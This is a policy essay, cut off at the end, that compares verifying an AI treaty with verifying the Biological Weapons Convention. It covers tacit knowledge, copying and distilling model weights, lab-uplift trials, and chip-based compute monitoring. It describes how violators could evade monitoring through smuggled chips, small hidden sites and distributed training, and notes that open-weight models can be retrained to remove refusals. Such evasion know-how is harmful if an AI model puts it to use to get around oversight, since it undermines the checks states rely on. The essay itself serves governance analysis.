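AI and biological weapons may also differ in generality, which the four properties don't cover. Biology has many uses, but the Convention bans only the hostile ones, which almost nobody in civilian biology pursues. An AI treaty could do the same by banning a particular kind of weapon. A treaty that limited the abilities of AI models in general would restrict systems that offices, hospitals and laboratories use every day. Hatz finds that proposals for controlling military AI often cover only specific, well-defined capabilities, partly because broad bans are difficult to verify.

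Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what states do than what they possess. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves. But a navy can see another navy's ships come too close, while much of what a government does with AI happens inside its own computers. Generality therefore probably makes AI harder to inspect than biology, which strengthens the gloomy prediction.

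The other difference is military value. Governments found it easier to give up biological weapons because many thought the weapons had little military use. Allen told Simonite that "some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible", and that armed forces around the world had essentially put AI in that class. Simonite compares AI with aircraft, whose military use the leading powers agreed to ban at The Hague in 1899. They let the ban expire five years later and used aircraft in the First World War.

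If AI is that valuable, the Convention may be a poor guide whether or not inspection is feasible. A state risks little by accepting an unverified ban on a weapon it considers nearly useless, since a rival who cheats gains little, but it risks far more if the forbidden technology could decide a war. Governments might then refuse to sign anything or insist on inspections as a condition of signing, and either outcome would be more likely than another unverified ban like the Convention.

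Allen was speaking about AI in general, however, and armies can want AI for logistics and intelligence without wanting every kind of AI. A system that its own makers could not control would have some of the drawbacks of an epidemic, which can spread back to the country that started it. Such AI may also resemble biological weapons in its military value, and states might give it up as readily as they gave up germ warfare.

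## Tacit knowledge and copyable model weights

Premise 1 groups AI with biotechnology partly because both depend more on knowledge than on scarce materials. But a biologist's skill can take years to acquire and is hard to pass on, while a finished AI model is a file that a thief could copy in hours.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

Information is anything people record in symbols, such as a manual or a computer file. Explicit knowledge is what someone can put fully into words or formulas, so others can learn it from the record. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practicing and working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. A driving manual contains explicit knowledge, while a driver uses tacit knowledge to sense that the car is about to skid.

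*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand. Communal knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know only part of the work. Better documents can capture the weak kind, and a person can acquire much of the somatic kind by practising alone. Communal knowledge is harder to obtain, because a government that lacks it has to build a team or bring one in.

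### Evidence from weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that intangible factors such as skill, organisation and management hold biological weapons programmes back. Secrecy makes the problem worse by restricting the spread of knowledge within a programme.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a later article by the same scholar, describes the clearest case, a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive written protocols to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it from the documents. They needed five years, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed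 from the original.

This case is unusually informative because the plant had the documents, the samples and the backing of a superpower. It mainly lacked people who had done the work before. In most other programmes several things went wrong at once, so it is harder to tell how much a lack of tacit knowledge contributed to the failure.

Iraq's programme started with a fairly strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, lost some of its tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Both cases come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. According to the book, Soviet, Iraqi and Aum leaders punished failure so severely that staff sometimes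 reported false results, which kept the programmes from learning from their mistakes.

Aum did succeed in making a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A study of the cult suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, which a trained chemist might be able to make from documents. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on how policymakers treat the subject, notes that other scholars disagree and hold that tacit knowledge matters in every science. The sociologist Harry Collins finds it even in using a bread machine.

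Analysts have often overlooked this kind of knowledge. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines American assessments of Soviet anthrax work, Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories, and two experiments in synthetic genomics. According to Patel's write-up of a talk by Vogel, she argues that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a weapon requires. Revill and Jefferson (2014) applied the point to the Convention. They accept that information technology has partly eroded some tacit knowledge, but argue that ignoring the rest distorts perceptions of the threat from dual-use biology.

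In the same roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defines success, so a programme can count as a failure because it did not satisfy its generals. He notes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. By the book's account, the Soviet Union was then still years away from large-scale testing of its anthrax weapon. Hymans adds that South Africa's programme, which the book also counts as a failure, did produce the assassination weapons that were its main task. The history is therefore good evidence that tacit knowledge delayed reliable military weapons, but weaker evidence that it prevented dangerous ones.

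The rarity of biological attacks doesn't settle the matter either, because few people want to carry one out. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said that biological weapons are not only hard to make but also bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can usually get a bomb or a gun more cheaply.

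### Kits, robots and hired laboratories

Critics of the tacit knowledge argument reply that technology keeps reducing the skill biology requires. Commercial kits supply ready-made materials with instructions, robots do repetitive work that once required manual skill, and contract laboratories will run an experiment for a fee. A customer can benefit from a contract laboratory's tacit knowledge without acquiring it, though the laboratory may refuse the job.

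Jia and colleagues add that basic laboratory skills were never very difficult. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. But they say that learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. Stepnogorsk lacked those skills, so this account is easier to reconcile with the Soviet case than the essay's title suggests.

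Scholars have long doubted that new techniques "de-skill" biology. In 2014 *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* described this belief as a dominant narrative in policy circles and disputed it as one of several myths. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* observes that people have made similar predictions about each major innovation since the 1980s. It also argues that protocols always need adapting to local equipment and expertise, and that a weapons programme has many later stages that laboratory shortcuts do not help with. Past false alarms are a reason for caution about new predictions, but they do not show that automation will never remove the need for tacit knowledge.

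Automation has not yet removed the need for hands-on skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, reports that "cloud laboratories", where researchers send instructions to robots over the internet, are starting to reduce that need. But many bioengineering tasks still have too many steps to automate fully.

Specialists disagree about how many people the barrier stops. Olvera asked two of them to estimate how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes. One put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000. The other estimated 40 to 70, mainly because he thought the work was harder and the chance of going unnoticed much lower. Because expert estimates differ so widely, nobody can say precisely how much protection a given advance in automation would remove.

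### Why a model's skill fits in a file

AI models acquire skills through training, much as people do through practice. Developers can't write out rules for translating a poem or finding an error in a long program, and nobody can read such rules off the finished weights. In that sense the model's skill is as tacit as a craftsman's. But the skill is also information, stored as numbers in a file, so someone who obtains the file gets the skill without having to hire the people who trained the model.

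Copying the file is quick. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter it would take about 4.4 hours. A careful developer could slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, a thousandth of the speed, the same one-terabyte copy would take about 93 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing. But a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the developer would have to control physical access as well.

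The recipient needs hardware to run the model but does not have to adapt the weights to a new site the way the staff at Stepnogorsk had to adapt their protocol.

### Theft, open release and imitation

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Employees can also steal from developers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. Ding took documents rather than weights, but an employee with access to weights could presumably take them in a similar way. Good security can reduce this risk while the weights are still secret.

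An open release makes a model's weights public. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A developer that regrets such a release can delete its own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

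This applies to specialised biology models as well as chatbots. Transformer reports that most biological design tools, which predict or design molecules such as proteins, are open source. It also cites research by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available.

A developer can imitate a strong model without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the developer puts many questions to the strong model and trains another model on the answers. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, to improve the reasoning of much smaller models. The copy is imperfect because the new model learns mainly the skills shown in the collected answers.

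Companies also accuse one another of doing this without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its models. The accusers compete with the accused, and outsiders can't easily check such claims or tell how much the imitation helped. The method is standard, though, and a company that sells access to a model has to show customers the answers that an imitator wants.

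Open release and imitation together limit how long a capability can stay with its first developer. This is usually measured by the lag between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months, and it is still a matter of months. If it were six months, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available for download in July, unless the developers of open-weight models chose to withhold it. The average can mislead, however, because an open-weight model may match closed models on popular tests and still trail them in a rarer skill, which could be the one a treaty covers.

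### What AI developers still learn by practice

Someone who steals a model acquires its abilities but not its developers' skill. Developers rely partly on experience for many judgements in training a frontier model, such as which data to include, which small experiments will predict a large model's behaviour, and whether a strange measurement is a warning or noise. They also have to keep a huge system running. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A team that had never handled such a system would probably lose far more time to each interruption. Much of this knowledge is shared across the team, since no single engineer understands every part of a frontier training run.

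Serving a model to millions of people takes practice too. Engineers have to divide the model among many chips, combine requests from different users and keep the answers fast and affordable. A government running a stolen model for a few hundred analysts would need much less of this skill than a company selling access to the public.

In AI, then, tacit knowledge mainly slows a rival's attempt to build the next model, whereas in biological weapons programmes it slowed the use of existing designs. A thief who stole a model's weights but lacked the developer's expertise would have a model that gradually fell behind the frontier. Its abilities would not fade, however, and the release of more capable models would not make the dangerous ones safe.

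AI may also make its developers' tacit knowledge less of a barrier to copying their work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio have built a test of whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers withhold details of these tools to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this protection may fail if an agent can fill in the missing details. Someone using the agent would then need neither the weights nor much of the original team's expertise.

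### Trials of AI assistance in biology

Chatbots could make biotechnology more like AI if they supplied the skill that biologists now learn by practice. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much using an AI model improves a person's performance on a task.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first studies, which tested planning rather than laboratory work. In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students used chatbots, and the organizers concluded that the technology would make dangerous knowledge widely accessible. But the exercise had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 people, as did OpenAI in a study of 100, half of them biologists with doctorates. Neither study found a statistically significant uplift from the models tested, which are now long out of date.

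By early 2025 the models had improved a great deal. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, whose team wrote the test to probe hands-on knowledge, told Transformer that some knowledge may seem tacit only because people can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. This would include *weak* tacit knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested a similar idea in teaching, comparing guidance that a model drew from tutoring conversations with guidance from interviews with expert tutors. Neither the virology test nor the tutoring study shows that a model can pass on somatic tacit knowledge.

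The largest laboratory trial tested this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a session on using AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions.

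Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so AI access could have considerably lowered or considerably raised the chance of success.

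Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who did not finish a procedure, the AI group got further on average. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if part of what they lacked was the chance to watch someone do the work.

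But poor manual skill may not have been the main problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks, concentrating on one task with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people had planned correctly and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had gone on to use an unworkable plan, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people had attempted the hands-on step with a workable plan, so the success rate at that step could be as high as 41%.

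They acknowledge that the people with faulty plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Those who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case 41% would be too high for the whole group. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and any obstacle caused by bad advice will shrink as the advice improves.

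Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article draws almost the opposite conclusion from such errors, arguing that novices will remain stuck because they cannot recognise them. The two accounts match on what happened to beginners who trusted a 2025 model, but differ on how much difficulty remains once the advice is right. Repeating the trial with current models would provide the best evidence on that question.

AI already helps novices substantially with purely digital work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2026 study in which participants solved eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Developers have also begun to test AI on laboratory work without a human novice. OpenAI's latest system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, includes a simulated exercise that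 measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). If robots could reliably carry out such a model's instructions, a person's lack of manual skill would matter much less.

An increase in laboratory uplift would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Lack of skill is only one obstacle, and most people who overcame it would still have no wish to do harm.

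These trials are also more relevant to individuals than to governments. A state can hire experienced biologists. Its harder problem is getting large teams to work together in secret, and no uplift trial has measured whether AI helps with this. AI could therefore make terrorism easier without much changing the problems that a treaty between states has to address.

### Containment after release

Tacit knowledge gives governments some control over biological weapons even when they cannot restrict the materials. The knowledge belongs to particular people, who have to stay together and keep practising. When the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments feared a "brain drain" of its weapons scientists to hostile countries and groups, which Vogel examines in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*. Governments can at least offer such scientists other work or watch where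 they go. If a team breaks up, its communal knowledge tends to disappear, and a successor would have to rebuild it.

Model weights don't decay, and they can reach another country without anyone emigrating. Secrecy did great damage to the biological programmes, but it hardly hinders the user of a downloaded model, because a small group can run the model in private and still get everything its developers trained into it. AI may therefore be harder to contain after release than biotechnology.

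The term "knowledge-based" in premise 1 therefore covers two different situations, because a model that anyone can download can spread without the slow transfer of skill that has helped to limit biological weapons. This difference strengthens the prediction that inspectors could not verify a ban on *possessing* such a model, but it makes the Convention a less reliable guide to what states would accept. Governments could tolerate an unverified ban on biological weapons partly because cheating was slow and often failed. They might be less willing to tolerate one if a cheater needed only a file and the hardware to run it.

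Until a model is released, a developer that has kept the weights secret holds them in a limited number of places, and other countries can't obtain the model without stealing it, imitating it or training their own. An agreement to contain a dangerous model would have to take effect before release, because afterwards no inspector could establish how many copies existed.

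## Computing hardware as a physical bottleneck

If an agreement has to take effect before a model's release, inspectors need to learn about training while it is happening. For frontier models this may be possible, because training occupies tens of thousands of scarce chips in large buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. Biology has no equally scarce input. This difference is a serious problem for premise 1, which groups AI with biotechnology partly because neither seems to need anything like bomb-grade uranium.

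### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Very few companies can make one, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other firms design the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for nearly all of them. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch patterns smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies the processor with data. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls and relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its chips made up roughly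 6% of the total in 2025.

Inspectors could best count AI chips at the packaging and memory stages. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. An inspector at a processor factory would mostly see parts for phones and other products, while one at a packaging plant would mostly see AI chips and could check their number against the memory shipped by the three suppliers. Inspectors could also track ASML's machines, which weigh about 165 tons each, to learn where a new factory might open.

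AI Frontiers objects that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which needs a good that outsiders can't get elsewhere. But inspectors can count chips without withholding them, as a cartel must. The objection becomes serious if a country builds its own chip supply chain and refuses to let inspectors count the chips it makes.

Counting at the factory also misses the chips that companies have already sold. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners, and estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for after further tracing. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about four years after its release, but old chips could still train weaker models, and better methods make weaker hardware more useful.

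### A training run in numbers

Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, an operation being one addition or multiplication. Suppose also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. With 100,000 chips, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. Each draws around 1,000 watts, so together they need about 100 megawatts.

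A developer can also use fewer chips and run them for longer. With 10,000 chips the same run takes about 290 days, and with 1,000 it takes about eight years. A patient violator could therefore manage with a site a tenth of the size, but one a hundredth of the size would take too long.

This protection weakens as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, developers would need a ninth as much after two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that level in 29 days would then take about 11,000 chips instead of 100,000.

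The true rate is probably faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, 10,000 chips would be enough after one year and 1,000 after two. Ho calls the evidence shoddy because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and models soon reach the top score on the tests used to compare them.

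Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of about 1.6 times a year with training data and model size held fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, giving most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute that any developer has used to match an existing level of ability. A treaty violator would want to do something similar, but the estimate also includes developers' gains from imitating stronger models.

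| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips for the same 29-day job after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 39,000 | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 16,000 | 2.5 years |
| Illustrative rate | 3 times | 11,000 | 2.1 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 1,000 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 times | 28 | 7 months |

The fastest rates of algorithmic progress may not apply to small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. If this pattern holds,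 a treaty that capped the largest runs might also slow the erosion of the hardware bottleneck. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Each year, inspectors may therefore find it easier to detect frontier work and harder to detect someone reproducing frontier results from two years earlier.

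### Monitoring proposals and how ready they are

The simplest proposal is a chip registry. The packaging plant would record each chip's serial number, every later owner would report sales and transfers, and inspectors would compare the registry with the chips they find in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that states could track new chips this way today because so few factories make them, but their analysis excludes legal and commercial obstacles.

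A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location.

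*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals of this kind. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but a treaty could use the same equipment. In March 2026 the industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed Foster's account. In mid-November 2026 the Senate was still considering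 adding the bill to its annual defence legislation.

Data-centre inspection needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This would show where the chips were but not what they were being used for. If a state could not show that a site was following the rules, inspectors could watch the state switch off the chips, but this would also stop all the site's permitted work.

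Monitoring what the chips do is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to do it, for sites with thousands of chips:

- **On-chip records.** Security features inside the chip would log traces of its work for confidential analysis. These could give the most complete picture, but a state would have to trust chips that a rival's companies had designed, and some older chips might need replacing.
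- **Network taps.** Separate devices would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work that the operator had declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware.
- **Power meters and other sensors.** These would help inspectors estimate how much computing a site had done in total, so that they could tell whether the operator had declared all of it.

Inspectors could also check training logs. During training, a developer regularly saves the unfinished weights. The developer could give inspectors these saved versions along with the code and data, and the inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether each version led to the next. The developer would worry about theft, so the rerun would have to take place on a small cluster that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster among the unfinished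 tasks.

These checks are used in what specialists call compute accounting. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days to use. If inspectors could confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, 450,000 chip-days would remain unexplained. That is too few to hide the example run, which takes 2.9 million chip-days, but enough to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations, which takes 290,000. As the size of a dangerous run falls, inspectors have to account for a larger share of the chips' time.

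A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology.

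Most of the other technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, although one type of secure add-on processor might take less than two years. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

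*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, is more optimistic about data centres. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Nuclear inspection also began with incomplete systems, and Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that each of the strongest succeeded a weaker one. A registry with basic inspections could be that early system for AI, if states accept that better monitoring can also expose more of their secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this exposure may make them less willing to agree.

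### Ways around the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and more than six times what the example run needs. Smuggling on this scale shows that export controls can be evaded, but it is weaker evidence that a treaty would fail. China's government had little reason to keep the chips out, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to declare them. If it wanted to cheat, however, it could start with the smuggled chips, which no register had listed.

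A state that had such chips would also need somewhere to put them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment, which includes a row of cooling towers that is unusual for a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one computer program that classified satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The evidence also does not cover deliberately disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site of 10,000 chips could complete the example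 run in less than ten months.

A violator could also divide the work among several sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one place. In distributed training, chips at distant sites exchange updates, and newer methods reduce how much they have to send. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each might then do the work of one large data centre, though probably less efficiently. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements to distributed training. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but expects that a skilled adversary might evade the providers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because a distributed run still needs all its chips even if no single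 site stands out.

Some gains in ability need no new training run. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better when they have more time. A developer could improve a model's results by using more compute each time it runs, and a limit on training would not apply. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Barnett points out that if a dangerous result needed a great deal of this extra compute, only large clusters could produce it, and inspectors might already be watching those.

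The biggest gap in hardware controls is finished weights, which a thief can copy in hours. Barnett estimates that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a ban on using a dangerous model would require inspectors to monitor even very small clusters. Deleting the model would not reassure other states, because developers save many copies on many machines during training, and nobody yet knows how to prove that none has survived.

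### Biology's nearest inputs

An order for synthetic DNA is probably the closest thing in biology to a chip order. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies, which have records of who ordered what and can refuse suspicious customers. Governments can monitor sales through these companies, as they can through chip makers.

An order for DNA reveals much less than an order for 100,000 chips. Small orders are routine in medicine and research, and the quantity hardly indicates the purpose. Living material, unlike chips, can also multiply after delivery, so inspectors could not determine from purchases how much a laboratory held. In this respect organisms are more like model weights than chips. Synthesis records can help stop an individual buyer, but they could not support an account of a whole country's holdings like the one the IAEA keeps for nuclear material.

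Specialised equipment has the opposite problem, because it is durable and easy to count but has too many ordinary uses. Daley's example is a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. AI chips are also dual-use, and a data centre may serve scientists, businesses and an army. But training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and very few organisations have that many. Biology has no comparable minimum size, so inspectors cannot ignore most laboratories and concentrate on a few.

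### Which rules inspectors could check, and for how long

The hardware bottleneck best supports a rule requiring states to declare their largest training runs or keep them below an agreed size. Inspectors could start by checking compliance with a registry and visits, and add technical methods as they matured. Compliance would remain checkable as long as a few companies made nearly all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that concentration to last for some years.

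Better methods make this rule less useful, because models trained below the limit gain the abilities that worried governments in the first place. The rule does not become harder to enforce, since 10²⁶ operations require the same chips whatever the model learns from them. If Ho's best guess about the pace of progress is right, states would have to lower the limit about tenfold every year to keep up. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set strict limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A violator could reach 10²⁴ operations by running only 1,000 chips for 29 days, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

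A rule against reaching a particular level of ability would therefore work only for a short time. If that level takes 10²⁶ operations today, a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach it in a month-long run about one year from now at Ho's best guess, or a little over three years from now at the slow end of the range. Inspectors would have longer if they had already registered nearly every chip, because a hidden site would have few unregistered chips to draw on. A violator willing to run the cluster for more than a month could reach the level sooner.

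The hardware bottleneck helps little with rules on using a finished model, unless that use requires a large cluster, and hardly at all with a ban on possessing weights. Harack and colleagues also see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, which are outside data centres.

Premise 1 is therefore wrong about frontier training today, but it becomes more accurate for any given level of ability as the compute needed to reach that level falls. States could try to slow this fall by restricting research into more efficient training, as Barnett proposes. Inspectors would then have to track researchers and interview them about their work. Barnett thinks this might be possible while few people can advance the frontier, but much less feasible once AI systems can do the research themselves. By then, an agreement that began by counting chips would depend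 on controlling knowledge, as a ban on biological weapons largely does.

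## What verifying a ban on biological weapons would require

United Nations inspectors uncovered a biological weapons programme in Iraq in the 1990s, so it is too strong to say that nobody could verify a ban on biological weapons. Inspectors of AI data centres could start by counting chips, but biology has nothing as easy to count, which is the main reason many people hold that view. That view would make the Convention a good example for premise 2, which holds that a technology's own features largely determine whether inspectors can check a ban.

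### Why counting fails

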